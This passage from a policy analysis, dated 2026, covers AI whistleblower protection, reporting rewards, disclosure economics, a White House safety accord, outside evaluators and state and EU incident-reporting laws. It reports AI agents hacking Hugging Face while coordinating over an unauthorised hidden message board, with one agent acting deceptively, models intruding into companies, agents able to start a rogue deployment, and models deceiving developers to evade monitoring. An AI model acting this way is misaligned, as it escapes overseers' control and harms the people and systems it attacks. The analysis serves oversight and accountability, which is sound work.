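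Gitau and colleagues also want stronger penalties. A company could be fined up to 1% of its worldwide annual revenue for each act of retaliation, or up to $50 million if its revenue were $5 billion. Managers who knowingly retaliated could go to prison for up to a year, or up to five years if the report concerned a substantial and specific danger. Most AI whistleblowers would be reporting such a danger, so the five-year maximum would usually apply. The threat might make managers more careful, but it might also make them afraid to dismiss an incompetent employee who had once raised a concern.

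### Agreements that discourage reports

The bill's ban on waivers would not stop a company from asking employees to sign a contract that appeared to take away their protection. Gitau and colleagues propose a ban, modelled on SEC Rule 21F-17, on agreements that could reasonably seem to restrict protected reports. An agency could then act against the contract before anyone had tested it.

The bill would make such agreements unenforceable rather than ban them, which LawAI describes as the less controversial option. This approach may be easier to pass, but it mainly helps employees who already know their rights. A ban would put the duty on the company's lawyers, who write the contracts and can add an exception in one sentence.

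The two groups also differ on what an employee must believe to be protected. LawAI suggests protecting anyone who reports a substantial and specific danger in good faith, while Gitau and colleagues accept the bill's requirement of reasonable belief. A good-faith standard would protect a junior employee who sincerely misunderstood a test result. Under the reasonable-belief standard, she would have to check the result first, which gives companies some protection against careless accusations.

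### Going public as a last resort

Gitau and colleagues disagree with LawAI most over public disclosure. They would protect an employee who goes to the press or the research community after other channels have failed to act within a reasonable time. She could also go public at once if she reasonably believed that the danger was imminent and serious, or that reporting elsewhere would be futile or lead to retaliation or hidden evidence. Their proposal would not protect the disclosure of classified information. LawAI would protect reports made through the proper channels, and warns that a broader law could help foreign powers reproduce dangerous capabilities.

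Government employees already have some legal protection for disclosing information directly to the public, although the analysts call such disclosure by employees unprecedented in American law. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled in favour of Robert MacLean, an air marshal whom the government fired after he told a reporter about a plan to remove marshals from some overnight flights. This protection has limits, and federal agencies, unlike AI companies, don't have commercial rivals that could copy their work. Still, MacLean's case shows that American courts can handle such claims.

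The futility condition would be the hardest to apply. Many employees distrust regulators, and someone determined to talk to a journalist could nearly always find a reason to think an official report was pointless. A law could require evidence, such as an earlier report that the same office had ignored. It could also limit what a whistleblower may publish. The Heron evaluator could tell a newspaper that the model had shut down a replica of a power network and that her managers were still using it, without explaining how the attack worked or how to get round the filter. Competitors would learn something about Heron's abilities, but not enough to build a copy.

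Companies also have reason to resist because safety teams need to write down alarming possibilities before they know whether those possibilities are real. If a rough draft might reach a senator or a newspaper, managers may invite fewer people to meetings and put less in writing, and a danger could then go unnoticed. Nobody has measured this effect in AI companies. The risk seems greatest with public disclosure, since newspaper readers, unlike officials, can't ask for the rest of the file before drawing a conclusion. The bill reduces the risk a little by protecting internal reports as fully as external ones, so employees don't have to go outside the company to gain legal protection.

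### Paying people to report

These changes would reduce an employee's losses, but they would not pay her for taking the risk. Under the Dodd-Frank Act, someone who voluntarily gives the SEC original information that leads to more than $1 million in sanctions can receive 10 to 30 percent of the money collected. The percentage applies to the whole amount, so a case that brings in $10 million can earn the whistleblower between $1 million and $3 million. She can remain anonymous while the case proceeds if a lawyer submits the information for her.

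The SEC reported awarding nearly $600 million to 68 people in the 2023 fiscal year, including $279 million to one person. In 2024 it awarded $255 million to 47 people. Most people who send tips receive nothing. The agency received about 25,000 tips in 2024, and two people sent more than 14,000 of them. An AI office with a small staff would need a way to deal with people who send thousands of tips.

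The best evidence on the quality of the claims that rewards attract comes from the False Claims Act, which lets private individuals sue over fraud against the US government and keep a share of the money recovered. *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) studied court rulings that made these rewards more attractive in some parts of the country. People there filed more lawsuits, the government joined a larger share of them, and a larger share ended in settlements. If the rewards had mainly attracted weak claims, those shares should have fallen.

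An earlier study of corporate fraud by Dyck, Morse and Zingales also suggests that rewards encourage employees to expose fraud. Employees exposed 41% of cases in health care, where the government is a major customer and False Claims Act rewards are common, compared with 14% in other industries. But health care differs from other industries in many ways, so rewards may explain only part of the gap.

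Financial rewards can also discourage reporting. *The Incentives Matrix* (Feldman and Lobel, 2010) surveyed more than 2,000 employees about hypothetical misconduct and found that when a case already provoked strong moral feelings, a reward could be unnecessary or even reduce reporting. Many AI safety researchers have such feelings about their work. However, *Motivating Whistleblowers* (Butler, Serra and Spagnolo, 2020) found in a laboratory experiment that rewards increased reporting and did little to displace people's moral motives. Neither study involved people with millions of dollars at stake, and the field evidence comes from fraud cases, where investigators can usually establish what happened and how much money was lost.

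SB 53's fines, at most $1 million per violation, are too small to support rewards like the SEC's, which require sanctions above that amount. If California dropped the threshold and kept the SEC's percentages, a maximum fine would produce an award of $100,000 to $300,000. The largest possible award would be less than 9% of the Heron evaluator's $3.5 million in vested and unvested equity, and less than half of the $658,750 she could expect to lose by reporting.

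Even that comparison overstates the award's value to her, because she would be paid only if her report led to a fine. If she thought the chance was one in five, a $300,000 award would have an expected value of $60,000. To cover her expected loss at those odds, California would need to fine the company about $11 million. If the company's use of Heron breaks no law, there would be no fine and she would receive nothing.

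Much larger fines would make rewards worth having, but they would also strengthen the objection that people report for selfish reasons. An employee entitled to 30% of a $50 million fine might let a violation grow before reporting it, or skip the internal channel so that no colleague could claim the reward first. The SEC reduces the second temptation by treating an employee's claim as made on the day she reported internally, provided she comes to the agency within 120 days. It can also reduce her award if she waited unreasonably long to report. A self-interested report can still be accurate, and the SEC pays only after it has won a case.

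Gitau and colleagues mention another possibility, accelerated vesting, in which an employee who won a retaliation case would receive her unvested equity at once. For the Heron evaluator, this would be worth $1.5 million, five times the largest award from an SB 53 fine. The payout would not depend on whether her company had broken a safety law, and she could not get it by exaggerating a danger unless the company also punished her.

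## Why might whistleblowers and voluntary disclosure still leave outsiders uninformed?

Even if Congress passed the AI Whistleblower Protection Act with every amendment its supporters want, someone would still have to decide to report. The Heron evaluator could report her test result without losing any money, but she might believe that the filter works, not want to get her friends into trouble, or be on leave the week of the test. The public might then never learn the result.

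### What one insider can report

Reports by insiders tend to come late, because an employee needs time to become sure that something is wrong and will usually raise it with her managers first. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the public learned of two OpenAI employees' warnings about poor monitoring only on 29 September, more than two months after the Hugging Face break-in.

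A report also covers only what the whistleblower saw. The evaluator who tested Heron may not know that another team has since retrained the model, or that a different test went even worse. Companies that fear spies try to give each employee only the information the job requires, and the better they do this, the less any single report can reveal.

Officials and journalists have to check what a whistleblower tells them. Without documents, they have only her word against the company's, but if she copies documents, she risks a trade-secret claim. Some warnings, such as Jacob Coxon's, contain nothing to check.

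### Problems that no employee sees

Employees cannot report a problem they have not noticed. In the Hugging Face incident, about 1,200 agents, each in its own sandbox, used a message board that OpenAI had not authorised (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there (Carson, 2026, *The people building the most powerful AI*). OpenAI took at least a week after the first problematic behaviour to realise that its own models had carried out the hack (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*). During that week, even a willing employee with full legal protection could not have reported that OpenAI's models were responsible.

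This may happen more often as AI systems take over research work. Suppose experiments that ten engineers would have run by hand are instead run by a hundred agents, supervised by two engineers who read summaries written by other agents. At most two people, rather than ten, might then notice something odd in the results, and they depend on the summaries. Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, suspects that OpenAI's use of AI in its own research had already made the company laxer about overseeing the training environment.

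Automated work usually leaves more written records than human work, which helps investigators afterwards, but only if someone reads them. Employees can also notice the conditions that make an incident likely. For example, the two who warned about monitoring at OpenAI didn't need to know about the message board to do so.

### The volunteer's dilemma

Even when many employees know about a danger, each may leave it to someone else to report. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann analysed this in *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985). Suppose *n* insiders know about a danger. If at least one reports it, all of them gain a benefit *v*, but each person who reports also suffers a loss *c*, which is smaller than *v*. Each insider would rather report than have everyone stay silent, but would most like a colleague to do it.

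In the symmetric equilibrium, every insider stays silent with the same probability, *q*, and none could do better by acting differently. An insider who reports gets *v* − *c*. An insider who stays silent gets *v* unless all *n* − 1 colleagues are silent too, which happens with probability *q*<sup>*n*−1</sup>, so on average she gets *v*(1 − *q*<sup>*n*−1</sup>). These two amounts must be equal, because otherwise everyone would choose the better option, and each person would then want to switch. Setting them equal gives *q*<sup>*n*−1</sup> = *c*/*v*, so the probability that all *n* insiders stay silent is *q*<sup>*n*</sup> = (*c*/*v*)<sup>*n*/(*n*−1)</sup>.

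| Cost as a share of the benefit (*c*/*v*) | Nobody reports: 2 insiders | Nobody reports: 10 insiders | Nobody reports: very many insiders |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 25% | 46% | 50% |
| 0.25 | 6% | 21% | 25% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 8% | 10% |

When the harm to an insider from reporting is half the benefit, each of two insiders reports with a probability of 50%, but each of ten reports with a probability of only about 7%. A report from anyone is therefore less likely with ten insiders than with two.

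Some of this fits AI companies well. If a report prevents a disaster, everyone benefits, but the person who made it faces dismissal and legal bills. OpenAI's old exit agreements created a similar dilemma. All departing staff stood to gain if someone exposed the terms, but only that person risked losing equity.

The model fits less well in other ways. Colleagues can agree to act together, as the 13 signatories of the Right to Warn letter did, although employees who fear a leak investigation may avoid such conversations. Employees can also wait to see whether someone else reports first, so some of the silence the model predicts would in practice be delay. One report may also not be enough to make officials act.

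Employees also differ in their willingness to report. Suppose each insider has a 5% chance of being someone who reports regardless of what the others do. The chance of at least one report is then about 10% with two insiders and 40% with ten, so extra witnesses help. *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017) tested the model in the laboratory. Individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, as the model predicts, but contrary to the model, larger groups were more likely to have at least one volunteer. The model seems better at explaining why each employee holds back than at predicting how the number of witnesses affects the chance of a report.

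Lowering *c*, the cost of reporting, helps whatever the number of witnesses. In the earlier example, reporting Heron would cost the evaluator $658,750 on average. If ten colleagues each faced that cost, and stopping Heron was worth $1 million to each of them, all ten would stay silent 63% of the time. Halving the cost would bring this down to 29%. If the only witness was an employee who valued stopping Heron at $500,000, she wouldn't report it at the full cost but would at half the cost.

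In the model, a sole witness who would gain more than she would lose by reporting always reports, because she can't leave it to anyone else. Automation could therefore make reports more reliable by reducing the number of witnesses, but the only one left could be someone with a visa and no savings, or someone who doesn't recognise what she is looking at.

### Why companies might be expected to tell

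Outsiders would need whistleblowers less if companies published what they knew, and according to a well-known economic argument, companies should want to. Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* each set out a version of it in 1981. In the simplest case, a seller knows how good its product is, can prove it at no cost, and may stay silent but can't lie.

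Suppose we measure the safety of AI companies on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. If every company stayed silent, customers would assume each one was average, at 0.5. Every company above 0.5 would then gain by publishing its evidence. Customers would realise that the companies still silent were between 0 and 0.5, with an average of 0.25, so those above 0.25 would publish too. The same reasoning would repeat until only a company at 0 had nothing to gain from publishing. Economists call this unravelling. If it worked for AI, Heron's developer would reveal its test result because its customers would otherwise assume something worse.

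The argument holds only if customers treat silence as bad news. In an experiment for *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), Jin, Luca and Martin found that people were not sceptical enough about what others chose not to reveal, and that those with poor results often withheld them. Disclosure must also do the company little harm. A company with a good safety record might still stay silent because details of its models' abilities can help competitors. Outsiders must also be able to check what the company publishes, which they usually can't do for an internal model.

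### Companies that may have nothing to report

Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) shows that unravelling can fail even when customers are sceptical and disclosure is free and easy to check. Some companies have no evidence to publish and can't prove that they have none, so a company with bad evidence can stay silent and hope to pass for one of them.

Take the same scale from 0 to 1, and suppose there is a 50% chance that a company has evidence about its own safety. Companies with evidence publish it if their safety is above some threshold, *t*. The silent companies are then a mixture. Half of all companies have no evidence, and their average safety is 0.5. Another 0.5*t* of all companies have evidence below the threshold, and their average is *t*/2. The average for a silent company is therefore

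(0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5*t* × *t*/2) / (0.5 + 0.5*t*).

A company exactly at the threshold must do equally well whether it publishes or not, so this average has to equal *t*. The equation simplifies to *t*² + 2*t* − 1 = 0, which gives *t* = √2 − 1, or about 0.41.

Companies with evidence below 0.41 stay silent, and customers treat them as if they were at 0.41. About 71% of all companies say nothing, and roughly three in ten of those are withholding evidence. Honest companies without evidence are undervalued, since their true average is 0.5. If customers believed that 90% of companies had evidence, the threshold would fall to about 0.24, because silence would look more suspicious.

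Customers know that developers test models before selling them, so they would notice if a model came out without a system card, and developers usually publish the card. Outsiders don't know that Heron exists, so they don't draw any conclusion from its developer's silence about it.

Companies also have a reason not to look too closely. Anthropic, to its credit, reviewed its 141,000 evaluation runs, but before that it could have truthfully said that it knew of no intrusions.

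### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, six companies made a joint promise to check their own models and let others check them. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, and OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump, whose administration now uses that term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

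1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and makes sure they don't get into other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and oversees the response.

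The accord created no legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding" and, as Basu reports, praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". The auditors report to the board, and none of the four layers sends their findings to the government or the public. If Heron's developer signed the accord and kept every promise, its directors should hear about the blackout test. That would help the evaluator, because her managers could no longer easily keep the result to themselves, but outsiders might learn nothing.

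In principle, the accord could still make voluntary disclosure work better. After an auditor has examined a company, the company can't plausibly claim that it has no evidence about its own safety, so customers have more reason to treat its silence as bad news. But they need to know when the auditor has finished. The September text gave no dates, but *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force in December. They are to hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. A White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* adds that each company "will aim" to have its board committee meet by 31 January too. The auditors have no deadline, so if a company has published nothing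 by the summer, its audit may have gone badly or may still be under way.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord also doesn't specify who may carry out an audit or what independence means. A company could choose a firm that helped design the controls under review, or agree on a scope so narrow that it leaves out the main risks. Desai's company sells AI assessments and would benefit from stricter rules, but anyone can check her criticism against the accord, which is one page plus signatures.

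The government can pressure companies without passing a law. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that in October the task force's leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or inadequate corrective action. They discussed no new rules, although one leader was to build a system through which companies would notify the government early of breaches and other problems. Companies had reason to take the warning seriously, since officials had already made Anthropic suspend a model in June.

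Such pressure mainly gets information to officials. In August, the White House and the companies settled on a voluntary framework for government review of frontier models. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that Washington didn't publish the rules. Outsiders therefore had no text to check compliance against.

### Outside evaluators

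So far the public has learned more from outside evaluators than from the accord. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and read their written reasoning. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that AI agents used inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running autonomously without human knowledge.

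The companies in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* could approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed, which gave them some control over what readers saw. The report acknowledges that it leaves out some interesting details that supported its key claims, and that it doesn't always mark the omission. METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication but did not ask for their approval. METR also says that its work relies on strong working relationships with companies, and that this influenced the project's design, including a "silent exit option". The name suggests that a company could withdraw without METR announcing it. If so, readers couldn't tell a company that had never taken part from one that left after seeing its results, the same difficulty Dye described.

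OpenAI set narrower terms for the investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) worked at the company's offices for six days in total and concentrated on 7 to 13 July, the period OpenAI had defined as in scope. Earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's investigation of itself were out of scope.

Reader comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* quote further terms of the investigation from the full report. The investigation was planned for two days, but OpenAI invited the investigators back twice after their first data proved too limited. They could not question the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had also closed to its own researchers. Because they had so little time, they relied heavily on another OpenAI model to read the transcripts. In a footnote, they call one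 of that model's analyses substantially misleading because it did not say explicitly that an agent had behaved maliciously and deceptively.

The investigators also stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. Their report is 91 pages long and OpenAI's own is 37, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Readers can reasonably trust the investigators' account of that week in July, but OpenAI chose the week, so readers have to rely on the company to know whether the behaviour was part of a longer pattern.

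An evaluator who depends on invitations has a milder version of the employee's problem, since a company that dislikes her report can decline to invite her again. In September, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman agreed to give independent evaluators continuing access similar to that of employees, which would make each invitation matter less. Carson welcomes this as meaningful progress but asks whether such oversight should depend on voluntary promises. Evaluators also need staff who will talk to them, and less than three weeks after the agreement, OpenAI dismissed METR's technical contact, reportedly over suspected leaks to Greenblatt.

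### The case for voluntary disclosure

Voluntary arrangements can move much faster than laws. The investigators published their Hugging Face report about six weeks after the period they studied, and the six companies agreed on dates for the accord about two months after signing it. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act has been before Congress for more than 18 months.

Evaluators with access to a company's records are also more flexible than disclosure laws. Legislators have to decide in advance what companies must disclose, and few people in 2025 would have thought to ask about agents that used a secret message board. An evaluator can follow up on anything strange in the records, within the agreed scope.

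Some companies have let outsiders criticise documents that they could have published without review. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would carry out sabotage. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible, though it called several of the supporting claims weak. It would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. In May, METR (2026) reviewed part of another Anthropic risk report and found that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. It also thought the survey provided little evidence about overall risk. An official who only checked that the report arrived on time would probably have missed both problems.

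Employees may also speak more freely to a collaborator than to an inspector who can fine their company. An engineer who expects a penalty has a reason to answer only the questions she is asked, but she might mention an odd result unprompted to an evaluator she trusts.

The accord's brevity can also be defended, because a stricter text might have had fewer signatures. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the accord "a start" and something the whole industry could agree on, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). Amodei, who wants much more caution than Zuckerberg, also called it a start. The accord allows for the possibility that its measures will later become law.

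Companies have still told outsiders a good deal. Nolan reports that OpenAI alerted more than 100 organisations to misaligned activity by its agents, although independent researchers had already exposed one incident that the company had reportedly known about for months. Anthropic's disclosure in July that its models had hacked three companies is harder to explain as a response to exposure, because Anthropic found the intrusions in its own records. The news about OpenAI that month may have led people to wonder whether its rivals had similar incidents, which in Dye's model would make silence more damaging to them. Anthropic may also have wanted a reputation for candour, which these simple disclosure models leave out because the company in them makes only one decision.

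Koch and his co-authors object that under self-policing a company shares only what it wants to. Anthropic's case is consistent with this objection, because Anthropic chose both to review its evaluation runs and to publish what it found. If a company with the same records had done neither, it would have looked to outsiders like a company with nothing to report.

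## What must AI developers disclose by law?

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required frontier developers to publish certain documents and report certain incidents. The European Union has its own reporting rules, and laws modelled on California's take effect in New York and Illinois on 1 January 2027. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three state laws by the think tank American Enterprise Institute, describes them all as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

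SB 53 followed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have made developers liable for some harms, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces lawmakers' later focus on transparency partly to the dispute over it. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called SB 53 "very light-touch" by comparison. SB 53 requires a company to publish its own safety rules, follow them, and tell the state when certain things go wrong, but it doesn't specify how safe a model must be.

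### Safety frameworks

A large frontier developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" on its website. The enacted text in the AGORA archive lists ten subjects the framework must cover. They include the thresholds the company uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards it applies as a result, its use of outside evaluators and its protection of unreleased model weights. The company must also describe how it manages risks from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model evades human oversight.

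The company decides what the framework says about each subject. If Heron's developer had promised not to use any model that can attack a power network until outside testers had approved the safeguards, it would be breaking the law by relying on a filter that only its managers had approved. If it had promised only that managers would weigh the risks, it would probably be complying.

The company must review the framework at least once a year. It can legally weaken its rules, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material change.

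### Transparency reports

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Smaller developers can publish a very short report that gives readers almost no information about whether the model is dangerous. It need only include a website address, a way to contact the company, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use.

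Large developers must also disclose summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card containing this information is enough. The company may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe, as far as it safely can, what kind of information it removed and why, and it must keep the full version for five years.

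A company must publish a transparency report only when it "deploys" a model, which means making it available to a third party. Giving a model to an outside organisation mainly for evaluation doesn't count. Heron's developer could use the model internally for years, and invite METR to test it, without publishing a report.

For models like Heron, large developers instead send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from internal use. They do this every three months, or on another "reasonable schedule" that the developer specifies. The office may show the summaries only to staff with a specific need to know.

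### Critical safety incidents

Companies must report four kinds of critical safety incident, nearly the same four that determine which employees SB 53 protects. The first is unauthorised access to a model's weights, or theft or alteration of them, that causes death or bodily injury. The second is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass. The third is losing control of a model, resulting in death or bodily injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

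The list for employees also includes thefts of weights that lead only to loss of property, but companies don't have to report these thefts. If a foreign intelligence service copied Heron's weights and had not yet hurt anyone with them, SB 53 would not require the developer to tell the state.

A single injury is enough to require a report if the company has lost control of a model, although the law doesn't define "loss of control". Property damage counts only if it falls under the definition of catastrophic risk, which has a threshold of $1 billion. If Heron escaped, attacked a real power network and did $400 million of damage without injuring anyone, the company could argue that it had nothing to report under the harm-based rules. The state could reply that the attack risked far more damage than it caused, since it is unclear under the law whether the actual harm must pass the threshold.

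Only the rule on deception covers events that harm nobody. It applies when a model deceives its developer and someone at the company concludes that this materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. It does not cover a model that openly ignores an instruction or deceives only a customer.

### Deadlines, confidentiality and fines

A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

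The report can be brief. According to the codified text on the legal database Counsel Stack, the official form must include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The law doesn't require the company to explain the cause or say what it has done to prevent a repeat.

Members of the public can also report incidents to the office. Officials must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public.

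Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from California's public records law. The state's Office of Emergency Services may pass incident reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. From January 2027, it must give the governor and legislature an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. Because so few companies train frontier models, even a short description could identify one, so officials may release little more than a count of incidents.

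Outsiders have little other information, so they depend heavily on SB 53's ban on false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A large developer can be fined up to $1 million, depending on severity, for each false statement, missing document, unreported incident or breach of its own framework. The fine clause that Kodama and Chen quote covers only large developers. A well-funded start-up with few customers could therefore be required to report an incident but face no fine under that clause for failing to do so.

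### New York's rewritten law

New York's legislature originally passed a much tougher law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. It would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that it allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones. Legislators removed its audit requirement after months of negotiations with "heavy industry influence", according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

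Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature to amend it. On 27 March 2026 she signed the amendments, which bring the act close to California's law, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

The current text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies California's list of reportable incidents word for word but gives companies 72 hours to report them instead of 15 days. The 72 hours begin when the company determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. California's 15 days begin when the company "discovers" the incident, a term that a company slow to investigate could interpret as giving it more time.

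For example, Heron's developer might find strong evidence on 1 March 2027 that the model has been hiding its actions from the monitoring system in a way that qualifies as an incident. The developer would have to report this to New York by 4 March and to California by 16 March. If its investigation lasted until 20 March, it might argue that the California deadline was 4 April.

A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will oversee the state's law and can write rules to implement it, whereas DWT notes that California's agency has no such broad authority. A developer needs the office's agreement to send its internal-use summaries less often than every three months. Large developers must also register with the office, disclose their main owners and pay a share of its costs.

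The fines are much smaller than in the original act, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. As in California, the public will not see individual incident reports. The office will send its first annual report to the governor and legislative leaders in 2028.

### Illinois and mandatory audits

Illinois became the first state to require independent safety audits of frontier AI developers when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed its law on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Most of the law takes effect in January 2027, but the audits start a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*.

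The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as passed by the state senate, uses California's definition of an incident and New York's 72-hour reporting deadline and fines. Under this version, companies must report incidents to both the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General, and the duty to publish a safety framework starts in 2028.

Every year, a large developer must hire an auditor to check whether it has complied with the law's transparency rules, including its own framework. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The auditor is allowed to see unredacted documents. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. By contrast, the auditors that companies promised to hire under the White House accord report only to the board.

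An audit of Heron's developer could reveal that managers had ignored a promise in the framework. But it would mainly test whether the company kept its promises, so a company with a weak framework could pass. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, who may be lenient in order to be hired again.

Jeremy Kudon, whose American Innovators Network represents start-ups, called the audits an "expensive requirement" for companies with few or no lawyers, according to WTTW News' *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*. The version the senate passed applies the requirement only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so this objection to it is weak. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026*, by Engine, another start-up group, argues that rules for the largest models still affect start-ups that build on them. Developers could pass some of the cost on to these start-ups,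 but an annual audit would be a small expense for a company with that much revenue.

### Serious incidents in the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European AI Office. The duty generally applies to models on the EU market that took at least 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations to train, a tenth of the American threshold. The code of practice explains how companies can comply and sets deadlines by type of harm. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

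These categories are much broader than California's. They would cover an attack on a power network that caused $400 million in damage, which is below California's billion-dollar threshold, and a theft of model weights that had not yet hurt anyone.

The EU also asks for more information than California does. Kodama and Chen explain that signatories must analyse the root cause, describe the chain of events and list the corrective measures they have taken or recommend. They must send updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. If a model deceived its developer, European officials should therefore learn how it did so, while Californian officials could receive just a two-paragraph report that it had happened.

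Companies that don't sign the code, such as Meta, still have to comply with the Act and show the Commission how they do so. The Commission's power to enforce these rules was due to start in August 2026. Article 101 of the Act allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in turnover, the maximum fine would be $300 million, which is 300 times California's maximum for one violation.

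The table compares the rules on reporting incidents.

| Law and start date | Who must report | What triggers a report | To whom | How fast | Does the public see it? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (January 2026) | Frontier developers | Any of the four critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services; an appropriate authority if life is at imminent risk | 15 days; 24 hours if life is at imminent risk | No; anonymised annual report from 2027 | $1 million per violation (large developers only) |
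| New York, RAISE Act (January 2027) | Frontier developers | Same four incidents | Department of Financial Services; an appropriate authority if life is at imminent risk | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is at imminent risk | No; anonymised annual report from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation (large developers only) |
| Illinois, SB 315 (January 2027) | Frontier developers | Same four incidents | Emergency agency and Attorney General; an appropriate authority if life is at imminent risk | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is at imminent risk | No; anonymised annual report from 2029 | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation (large developers only) |
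| EU, AI Act and code of practice (code since August 2025; enforcement due from August 2026) | Developers of the most capable models on the EU market | Serious disruption of infrastructure, cybersecurity breach, death, or other serious harm | European AI Office | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | No general duty to publish | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### Harm, near misses and capabilities

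None of the state laws would require an incident report about the Heron test, because Heron attacked a replica and didn't hurt or deceive anyone. Legislators can require a report when a model causes harm, nearly causes harm, or becomes capable of causing harm. Which of these they choose largely determines what officials hear about and when.

Most incidents on the American list count only if they cause harm. This rule is fairly easy to apply, since a death or a ruined transformer is hard to dispute, and it produces few reports. But officials learn of a danger only after it has caused harm, and a company can report an incident only if it knows its model was responsible. If criminals used a stolen copy of Heron to black out a city, months might pass before anyone connected the attack to Heron's developer.

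A near miss is a dangerous event that happens not to cause harm. Aviation safety depends heavily on reports of near misses. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports from American pilots, air traffic controllers and others, and the aviation regulator generally doesn't penalise people for unintentional violations that they report promptly. SB 53's rule on deceptive models can also cover near misses, because a model can deceive its developer without hurting anyone. The EU's rule on cybersecurity breaches can likewise apply before anyone is hurt.

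A near miss is easier to overlook than an injury, and easier for a company to dismiss as minor. But a broad definition of a reportable incident could produce more reports than officials can review promptly. In September 2026, companies and researchers were already investigating tens of thousands of episodes, most of which are not known to have caused harm. Five officials each reviewing four reports a day would need about four years to review 20,000. A narrower definition would save time but might exclude an important report.

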